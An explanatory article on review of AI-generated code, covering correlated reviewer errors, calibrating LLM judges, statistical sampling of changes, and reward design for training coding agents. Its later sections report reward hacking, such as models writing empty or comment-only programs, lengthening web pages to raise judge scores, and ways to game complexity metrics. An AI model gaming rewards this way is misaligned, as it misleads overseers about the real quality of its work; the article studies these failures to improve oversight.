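A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first missed. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, independently of each other, only 9% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second review catches nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case, because they share training data and therefore blind spots. Without a specification to compare the code with, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

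Using a different company's model may not make the errors independent either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem could grow as models improve.

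In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer, without running the program, returned it either unchanged or corrected. The table shows the percentage of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
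|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Reviewing its own code, GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 faulty programs, while Opus repaired 26 of them. Each model repaired three of the ten faulty programs by Opus. The reviewers differed much more in how often they broke working code. GPT-5.5 broke 13 correct programs by Opus, while Opus broke three of its own. A reviewer from another company can therefore make matters worse, and in this experiment the reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than its independence.

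These were self-contained puzzles with a right answer, and the results may not carry over to design. A model that would write inline rounding may also approve it when reviewing code, and no failing test case will expose the mistake.

Song's experiment covered a wider range of material but is weaker evidence. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Only ten of the pieces were code; the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The raw output of the same-model reviews is also missing, which makes their results hard to verify.

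### Remedies and their measured effects

Showing each pair in both orders requires only one extra judgment per pair and reveals verdicts that change with the order. Discarding those verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy on completions from 54.2% to 62.7%, but left the discarded pairs without an answer. It also doesn't correct a preference that holds in both orders, such as one for compact code.

Changing the prompt has helped little. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, including two that made the model reason step by step, and GPT-4-turbo's kappa for Java stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. In Song's experiment, a model reviewed its own work about as well in the original conversation as in a fresh session. Models trained as judges didn't reliably beat general ones either. Atla Selene 1 led on chat answers and Skywork Critic on edits, but Claude Sonnet 4 was better than both on completions.

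Rubrics are promising because judges do better on specific questions. But none of these studies ran the same judge with and without a rubric on the same design decisions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It also depends on the rubric's questions. "Is the code well structured?" gives the judge little more guidance than it had without a rubric. A question as specific as "Does every price go through `round_money`?" is close to a structural check and might be cheaper to run as one.

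Access to the repository may also help judges. Developers' replies show that AI reviewers lack context, and *Human-AI Synergy* suggests giving them build settings and past review decisions, but it doesn't measure the effect. Access alone may not be enough, since agents often fail to use code they have opened.

Several different judges can find more faults than one, as Song's mixed pair did. They will also raise more false alarms if any one of them can block a change. Requiring a majority reduces the false alarms but misses faults that only one judge noticed. Before adding a second model, a team could compare the mixed pair with two runs of the better model, which Song's pair didn't clearly beat.

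Even with these measures, a team doesn't know how good its judge is on the team's own code. To find out, it has to calibrate the judge by having its experts assess a set of changes and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. A random sample of 100 changes may be too small. If six of them are bad and the judge catches four, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Adding changes that maintainers have already rejected gives a better estimate of that rate. The team also needs ordinary changes to estimate the judge's false alarm rate, and it should recalibrate when the judge's model or prompt changes. With both rates, the team can also use a sample assessed by humans to correct the judge's overall totals. Errors in the judge's scores matter more if the scores also serve as a reward in training, because the agent can then learn to exploit those errors.

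## Human review when agents write most of the code

A team needs human verdicts on real changes to calibrate a judge, but when agents write most of the code, reviewers don't have time to read all of it carefully. The team has to choose what to read and work out what it can infer about the rest.

### How review changed at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through this change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and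 the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers, which covered more pull requests than human reviewers soon after the target was announced. The shares below are approximate.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
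|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds, even though the share of pull requests that received one fell from 39% to 21%, because there were three times as many pull requests. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but we can't tell from the records how many.

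Pull requests that got a review with comments also remained slow to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026 mainly because more pull requests merged without this kind of review.

### Why flat revert rates don't show that design held up

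Thinner review did not visibly increase reverts, which fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers also opened no more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written work than their overall activity would predict. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss maintainability.

Developers revert a change when it breaks something and they notice soon enough to remove it. Nobody would have reverted `refund_for` in its first year, because it gave the right refunds until the shop changed its rounding. By then other code might have depended on it, so a developer would probably have corrected the function instead of reverting the pull request.

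The revert rate also doesn't capture evolvability defects, such as misleading names and poor structure, which make up most of what reviewers usually find. If reviewers at this company had stopped catching these defects but still caught the others, the revert rate could have stayed the same.

He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. Reverts therefore fell as a share of pull requests, but their number rose, and the number determines how much disruption a team has to deal with.

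### Other firms and open-source projects

This company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so it may be an extreme case. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a working paper covering 718 firms, uses records from the analytics company Jellyfish to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August 2026 version, coding agents raised lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which took longer, involved more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

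A November revision covers 655 firms, with data through August 2026. According to Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), in the revision pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, though the second result is borderline. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the claim after reading these results.

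Reviewers at the typical firm seem to have worked harder, while a growing share of code got no human comment at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both can be true of the same firm, because an average over the reviews that people carried out leaves out the pull requests that nobody reviewed. At that company, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same developer, even as the overall share of code with human comments fell.

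In open-source projects, by contrast, human review of agents' code became more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review in public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human-written pull requests. But the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent in 40.1% of cases, against 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so the direction of the trend is still in dispute.

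Developers report being short of time. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that the publisher LeadDev released in November 2026. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations use AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think they need more reviewing.

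Buying an AI review product may not be enough. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try AI.

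### Reviewing a codebase that fewer people understand

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% thought reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture.

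Each poorly understood change makes the next review harder. A reviewer will notice that the inline rounding in `refund_for` duplicates `round_money` only if they know `round_money` exists, and people learn what a codebase contains mostly by writing code and reading each other's. Suppose the shop's reviewers know 80% of its helper functions and notice a duplicate whenever they know the original. Then suppose agents double the number of helpers, and the reviewers read only 30% of the new ones closely. The reviewers now know 55% of all the helpers, so they will miss 45% of duplicates instead of 20%, even though they are as skilled and careful as before.

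Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of loss comprehension debt and include it as a factor in their theory of how agents change review. Surveys show signs of it. In one by Newman and colleagues, half of those who answered the relevant question said that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, in which respondents said the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. These are opinions, and none of these studies tested how well the developers knew their own systems.

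The loss also limits how quickly a company can solve the problem by hiring. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November revision, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new reviewer has to learn a module before they can help much with it, and that takes longer if no colleague can explain it.

### What a random sample can show

If people can't review everything well, they can review a random sample well. Suppose that a share p of all changes have some kind of fault, and that a reviewer who always recognises it reads n changes picked at random. Each change is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so

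chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of changes are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty change.

The same formula gives an upper limit when the reviewer finds nothing. A clean sample has a probability of 5% when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for reasonably large samples the solution is close to

upper limit on p = 3 / n

If a sample of 100 changes has no faults, the team can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 3%. At any higher rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would have no faults. If a sample of 300 changes has none, the team can be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

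Neither formula contains the total number of changes. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 100 changes out of 20,000 are about as informative as 100 out of 2,000, so the time spent reviewing samples doesn't have to rise with the agents' output. If a careful design review takes half an hour, 100 reviews a month take 50 hours, or ten hours a month for each of five people. The typical developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues already spends six to ten hours a week on review.

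Reviewing a sample measures the fault rate but does little to lower it. If 60 of the month's 2,000 changes are faulty, a sample of 100 will catch about three of them and leave about 57 in the codebase. The team benefits only if it acts on the result, for example by requiring human approval again for some types of change. It should choose the fault rate that triggers this before it sees the data. It also has to allow for chance, since three faults in 100 changes is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%.

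### Choosing what to sample

A simple random sample gives every change the same chance of selection. A script should pick the changes, because people tend to choose ones that are short, interesting or already under suspicion.

In a risk-based sample, people review the changes most likely to do damage. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review any change to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structure or interfaces that several teams share. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. Risk-based sampling focuses reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm, but the results aren't representative of the whole codebase.

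A stratified sample divides the changes into groups and draws at random from each. Suppose that 200 of the shop's 2,000 changes this month touch payments, and that reviewers read 50 of those and 50 of the others:

| Group | Changes | Reviewed | Faulty | Changes that each reviewed one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 200 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Everything else | 1,800 | 50 | 1 | 36 |

The reviewers found 11 faults in 100 changes, but 11% is far too high an estimate for the whole month because payments make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the changes. Each fault has to count for as many changes as the reviewed change represents:

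overall rate = (10 × 4 + 1 × 36) / 2,000 = 3.8%

A team that sampled only payments changes would have found a rate of 20%, and reweighting could not have corrected it because nobody would have looked at the other 1,800 changes. Reweighting works only if every change had some chance of being selected and the team knows that chance.

In this example, stratifying barely improves the overall estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.9 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of 100. The benefit is a better estimate for payment changes, because a simple random sample would have included only about ten of them.

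A team can also review every high-risk change and a random sample of the rest, to check whether it is judging risk correctly. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Design faults are especially hard to predict. A new field on orders may look harmless even though it creates a second way to record an order's status. If reviewers keep finding such faults in the sample of "low-risk" changes, the team's definition of risk is wrong.

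### Correcting a judge's total with a human sample

An LLM judge can read every change, but its verdicts are biased and less reliable than those of people, who can read only a few. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference, a general way to combine the two. For a simple rate, it amounts to measuring the judge's bias against human verdicts on a random sample and subtracting that bias from the judge's rate for all changes, much as survey statisticians had long done with other easily collected but imperfect data.

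Suppose the shop's agents make 2,100 changes, and a script sets aside 100 of them at random for people to review. The judge flags 30% of the other 2,000. Of the 100, it flags 32 and people flag 24, so it flags 8 percentage points too many:

corrected rate = 30% − (32% − 24%) = 22%

The judge can be badly biased without spoiling this estimate, because the sample measures the bias. The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual changes. Its variance, the square of the standard error, is

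variance = V(judge) / N + V(people − judge) / n

where N is 2,000 and n is 100. V(judge) is the variance of the judge's verdicts, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. To get V(people − judge), each of the 100 changes scores 1 if only people flagged it, −1 if only the judge did and 0 if they agreed. If the judge alone flagged 12 changes and people alone flagged 4, the variance of these scores is 16/100 − 0.08² = 0.154. The total variance is then 0.21/2,000 + 0.154/100 = 0.0016, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%.

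The 100 human verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 24% with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the judge hardly helped in this case. The next table shows how the benefit depends on the number of disagreements when the totals stay at 32 and 24.

| Disagreements in 100 changes | Standard error | Human reviews needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 points | 217 |
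| 16 | 4.1 points | 111 |
| 30 | 5.5 points | 60 |

With eight disagreements, the judge helps more than a hundred extra human reviews would, but with 30, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. The judge in ProjDevBench disagreed with reviewers about 15% of the time even though it only had to check stated requirements, so a judge of general design quality could easily disagree too often to be useful.

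A later refinement avoids this by shrinking the judge's contribution according to how well its verdicts track people's:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. In the case with 16 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 22.9% with a standard error of 3.4 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 160 human reviews.

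The method requires the 100 changes to be a random sample from the same period and kinds of work as the rest. The judge must use the same model and prompt throughout, and nobody may tune the prompt on the 100 changes used to measure the judge's bias. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts before giving their own, or they may copy its mistakes. The confidence interval is unreliable for rare faults because it needs a reasonable number of flagged changes and disagreements.

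Even when all of this holds, the correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which of the 600 flagged changes are bad. In the case with 16 disagreements, people disagreed with 12 of the judge's 32 flags, so sending every flagged change back to the agents would cause a lot of needless rework. The correction may also be wrong for one module or one agent, because the judge could be too strict on payments and too lenient elsewhere. A team that wants separate rates needs people to review a sample from each module or agent.

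### Rare faults and unreliable reviewers

Random samples are a poor way to find rare faults. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including one. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 reviews, more than the number of changes the shop makes in a month. For faults that must not happen even once, such as a way to issue unlimited refunds, a team should have people review every change to the code where those faults could arise. It should also add whatever proofs or structural checks it can.

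The formulas above also assumed that reviewers are always right. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, which suggests that real reviewers are far from consistent. Let s be the chance that a reviewer flags a faulty change and f the chance that they flag a good one. Then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faulty changes and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. If 3% of changes are faulty, reviewers will flag 11.5%, nearly four times the true rate, and most of the changes they flag will be good. If the fault rate then doubles to 6%, the share they flag rises only to 13.0%. A team would need about 7,500 reviews in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 750 if its reviewers were perfect.

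A clean sample is also less reassuring if reviewers miss faults. When they catch 60% of faults, the upper limit after 100 clean changes is 3 / (100 × 0.6), or 5%, instead of 3%.

If a team knows s and f, it can solve for the true rate:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The team can estimate both rates by mixing in some changes whose quality it already knows, such as ones that caused trouble later and ones that several experts have approved, without telling reviewers which they are. When faults are rare, a small error in f changes the result a lot. In the example, if the true f is 10% but the team believes it is 8%, the formula gives 6.7% instead of 3%. It is more practical to have a second person check every flagged change, which removes many false alarms and adds little work.

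Some faults come to light only after the merge. Counts of these faults make recent changes look better than old ones, because people have had less time to run into their problems. To compare two periods fairly, a team should count the faults found within the same time after each merge, such as 90 days. It can also trace each late fault back to the change that introduced it and check whether a person had approved that change. This shows what reviewers tend to miss, but mostly for faults that affect users, since users don't report a duplicate rule that still gives the right answer.

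### Reviewing modules instead of changes

Some design problems emerge only from the combination of many changes. Suppose that over a year, agents add twelve options to the shop's checkout function, one pull request at a time. Each adds a yes-or-no input and a short branch, and a reasonable reviewer would approve every one. The function now has 4,096 combinations of options, and no one knows which ones make sense. A perfect reviewer could read a random sample of these changes, or all of them, and report a fault rate of zero. One of the programs in SlopCodeBench grew in much this way.

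A team can catch this kind of decay by reviewing whole modules. Each month, a script could pick a few modules at random, favoring those that have changed most, and an experienced developer would read each from beginning to end. The reader can go through Parnas's list of decisions likely to change and count the places a developer would have to edit for each one. At the shop, a reader who tried this with the rounding rule would search for other code that rounds money and find `refund_for`.

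Reviewing a whole module can also take less reading than reviewing every diff. If agents merge 60 changes of 100 lines each into a 3,000-line module, the diffs total 6,000 lines, and later changes have already replaced much of that code. The reviewer also learns how the module works now, which restores some of the understanding that later reviews depend on.

The main disadvantage of module reviews is that by the time anyone reads the module, other code may depend on its faults, and the team has to set aside time for repairs. Reviewers also can't easily tell which agent or instruction caused a problem. None of the studies above tested whether module reviews find more design faults per hour than reviews of single changes, so a team that tries module reviews should record the hours spent and the faults found for both kinds.

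### Reviewing a design before agents build it

People can also review a design before any code exists, when changing it takes almost no work. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team whose agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. A person reviews a written specification for each large feature, ideally with sketches of the screens, before agents build it in smaller pieces. Reading a few documents takes much less time than reading the dozens of pull requests that follow.

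In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. But more agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a pull request. Some interviewees explained that AI lets people quickly build a prototype and try the design out. Prototyping can be a good way to explore an idea, but a reviewer who first sees the design in a finished pull request may hesitate to ask for a different one.

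Early review also depends on reviewers who know the system. In Naur's compiler story, group A could correct group B's proposals at once because its members had built the compiler. A team whose developers have stopped reading the code will have nobody who can do this.

A proposal also covers only what its writer thought to mention. A specification for refunds with screen sketches would probably leave out rounding. The specification would be more useful if it also named the module that will contain the new code and the existing functions the code will call. A reviewer could then add "refunds must use `round_money` from pricing", and the team could add that dependency to its reflexion tool's list before the agent starts work.

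## Training agents on quality scores

Reviews and checks correct an agent's work one change at a time, while the company that trains the model can change its behavior on every future task. The company's choice of reward probably explains some of the faults that reviewers keep finding.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for resolving issues wherever a repository has tests, with other signals as supplements. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system for training coding agents, uses only test results.

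### Two patches with the same reward

CodeMidas uses an algorithm called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at one task and training compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the shop's refund function. Patch A calls `round_money` and patch B does its own rounding. Both pass every test and get a reward of 1, while the other two attempts fail and get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +1.

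Training therefore reinforces inline rounding as strongly as the call to the shared function. If three in four of the model's working patches round inline, training reinforces inline rounding three times as often as the better approach. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task, however much the patches differ in quality.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training small Qwen2.5-Coder models with a reward based only on tests. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from passing the tests on 59.0% of programming-contest problems to 66.7%, while the share of its solutions that satisfied the type-checker MyPy barely changed, from 15.8% to 15.0%. On 85 database tasks, the test pass rate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the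 share of solutions with no detected SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run their own database commands, fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. A reward that ignores a quality can therefore sharply reduce it if the easiest way to pass the tests is to write careless code.

Quality can also improve without being rewarded. *Beyond Passing Tests* ran thirteen current models through the same benchmarks and found that maintainability rose with general capability. Models also learn from a lot of human code before reinforcement learning starts, and a model that understands a codebase better may reuse more of it.

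### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

If rewards matter this much, models should improve fastest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers both kinds of task. It adds much longer tasks to METR's earlier work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities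 are still improving exponentially.

The update also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at these tasks too. On evaluation design, models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

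None of these judgement tasks involves organising a codebase, so the comparison with design quality is only an analogy. The slower progress may also have causes other than the reward, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Still, deciding where a rounding rule belongs looks more like designing an evaluation than fixing a failing test, because there is no quick check and judging the decision requires knowing what the code is for.

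### Rewarding clean analysis reports

The cheapest way to add quality to the reward is to run an analysis tool on every attempt. Yao and colleagues did this in a system called REAL:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the tool finds no defects and 0 otherwise. α sets the balance between the two terms, and code that doesn't run gets −1. The next table applies this to the refund example with α = 0.5, assuming an ideal tool that recognises inline rounding as a defect. The last column shows an alternative in which quality counts only if the tests pass.

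| Attempt | Tests only | REAL's formula | Quality counts only if tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, calls `round_money` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: works, rounds inline | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: wrong refund, calls `round_money` | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: wrong refund, rounds inline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patch A now scores higher than patch B, as it should. But REAL's formula scores a tidy function that refunds the wrong amount as highly as an untidy one that works, which is a reason to prefer the last column.

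On the contest problems, REAL raised the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that passed MyPy from 15.8% to 92.3%, with the same 66.7% test success as the test-only reward. Asking the untrained model for maintainable code had raised that share only to 23.1%. However, MyPy supplied both the reward and the final measurement. Types are also only a narrow part of maintainability, and `refund_for` would have earned the full quality reward.

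One comparison in the study suggests that two measures of the same quality can differ widely. For a set of security tasks, Yao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model using security tests instead of the analysis tool. The share of its solutions that passed the tool's checks rose only from 39.0% to 47.0%, compared with 82.9% for the model trained using the tool.

*Beyond Passing Tests* has better, though discouraging, evidence on independent measures. The review compared various techniques with best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the one ranked highest by a formula. Training-time techniques clearly beat best-of-n only on issue counts from their own analysers. Only 70 of the 628 studies reviewed measured any quality beyond the one they were trying to improve, so most published gains have never been tested in such a comparison.

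### Rewarding a judge's rubric

When an LLM judge supplies the reward, it is usually a weighted sum of the judge's scores on several questions:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

*Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, has a judge score the agent's work on seven questions. One, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the patch is minimal, fixes the root cause and stays within files the agent has read. The other six, with a combined weight of 0.85, are about how well the agent tested its work. If the judge gave patch A 0.9 for the quality of the fix and patch B 0.4, that would put A ahead by only 0.075, which B could make up with more convincing tests. The judge's scores rose during training, but since they were also the reward, the rise doesn't establish that a maintainer would have preferred the later patches.

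Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric to improve how an agent works. Test rewards can't discourage wasted steps, such as repeating the same tool call, if the final patch passes anyway. At each point in a task, a judge compared several possible next steps and chose the best on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The researchers kept only attempts whose final patch passed the tests, then trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 such attempts. It solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than a model trained on attempts selected by tests alone. The benchmark's hidden tests are independent of the rubric, so the gain doesn't just reflect the judge's preferences, but these tests measure whether code works, not how well it is designed.

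The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports the clearest gain on a human measure. The team, which develops Alibaba's language models, wanted a reward for building web pages. It first tried static judges, which score a page from its screenshots, sometimes with its source code. A judge with a detailed rubric ranked eight models in much the same order as people, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but matched people's verdicts on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When static judges supplied the reward, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code.

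The team then built an interactive judge. A planner lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form, a server carries them out in a real browser, and a model scores the recordings along with the source code. With this judge as the reward, output length stayed stable. In a separate experiment, the team had an intermediate Qwen model make four attempts at each task, used the judge to select the best ones, and trained the model on them. Its score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. So training on a judge's verdicts can produce work that people prefer, at least when they evaluate what users see, which doesn't include flaws in the code such as a rounding rule repeated in three places.

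To reward internal quality, the rubric would need questions about the codebase itself. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) takes a step toward this by basing its questions on the repository and scoring patches without running tests. For the shop, such a rubric could include a question about whether refunds use the pricing module's rounding function.

### Learning reviewers' preferences

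Nobody has to write a rubric if a model can learn from people's choices. Developers usually train such a reward model on pairs of alternatives, adjusting its scores so that they predict which one people chose:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts that 73% will choose A. The score then serves as the reward.

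*Themis* (2026) trains reward models for code in this way. The models are trained first on more than 110,000 general preferences about text and code, then on preferences extracted from GitHub commits, which supply many more examples of non-functional preferences than ordinary training data. Commits are noisy evidence, since a developer may replace code because it was hard to read, it was slow, or the requirements changed. The extracted preferences are also averaged over many projects, so training on them would not teach a model that a particular team raises exceptions where others return `None`.

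The Qwen Team decided against using a learned reward model for user feedback because it expected a stronger agent to exploit the difference between the model's scores and what users want. Instead, it trained directly on the feedback. A judge read conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant and labelled 535,737 exchanges. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. But more than three quarters of the complaints were about faulty execution or misunderstood requests. Engineers wouldn't have complained about problems they didn't notice, such as a second copy of a rounding rule.

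### Rewarding code that is easy to extend

Success on a follow-on change could also serve as a reward:

reward = tests passed (0 or 1) × share of follow-on attempts that succeed

This would come closer to rewarding maintainability itself than the other methods do. Patel and colleagues used follow-on changes to measure agents' code, not to train agents, so their experiment doesn't show how much training this way would help. It does give an idea of how much computation the training would take. If four new agents try to extend each of the four refund patches, every training task needs 20 agent runs instead of four. With four attempts per patch and a success rate near one half, the measured share of successes also has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Training can average out this noise over many thousands of tasks, but each of those tasks needs all 20 runs.

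The reward would also favour code that suits whatever changes the trainers had chosen. An agent might learn to add configuration options everywhere because some will suit the next request, leaving people with many options that nobody uses. This reward still seems worth trying. Patel and colleagues found that static metrics generally didn't explain which code was harder to build on, so rewarding cleaner static analysis reports is unlikely to be a good substitute.

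### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Some of this happens even when nobody is gaming anything. Suppose a patch's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. For patches chosen because they scored highly,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

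If the error in a quality score varies as much as quality itself, a patch that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. Training makes this worse because the agent can learn which features of code produce errors that raise the score, and write more of them.

When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early experiments, the model wrote empty programs or only comments, in which the tool found no defects. Qwen's lengthening web pages are a subtler example of the same problem. *Sphinx* (2026) trains models to review pull requests and rewards comments for covering items on a checklist. Because longer comments would cover more items, it also penalises length. In the re-evaluation by *Beyond Passing Tests*, agents revised their code in response to an analyser's warnings. The number of warnings fell, but an LLM judge rated the revised code lower for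 every model tested.

Complexity limits would be easy to exploit too. The erosion score in SlopCodeBench counts only functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. An agent could split a function with 18 branches into two equal parts, with the first calling the second. Each part would have a complexity of 10, and erosion would fall to zero. The score would be the same whether the split separated two distinct jobs, which improves the code, or fell in the middle of one job, which makes readers follow the same logic across two functions.

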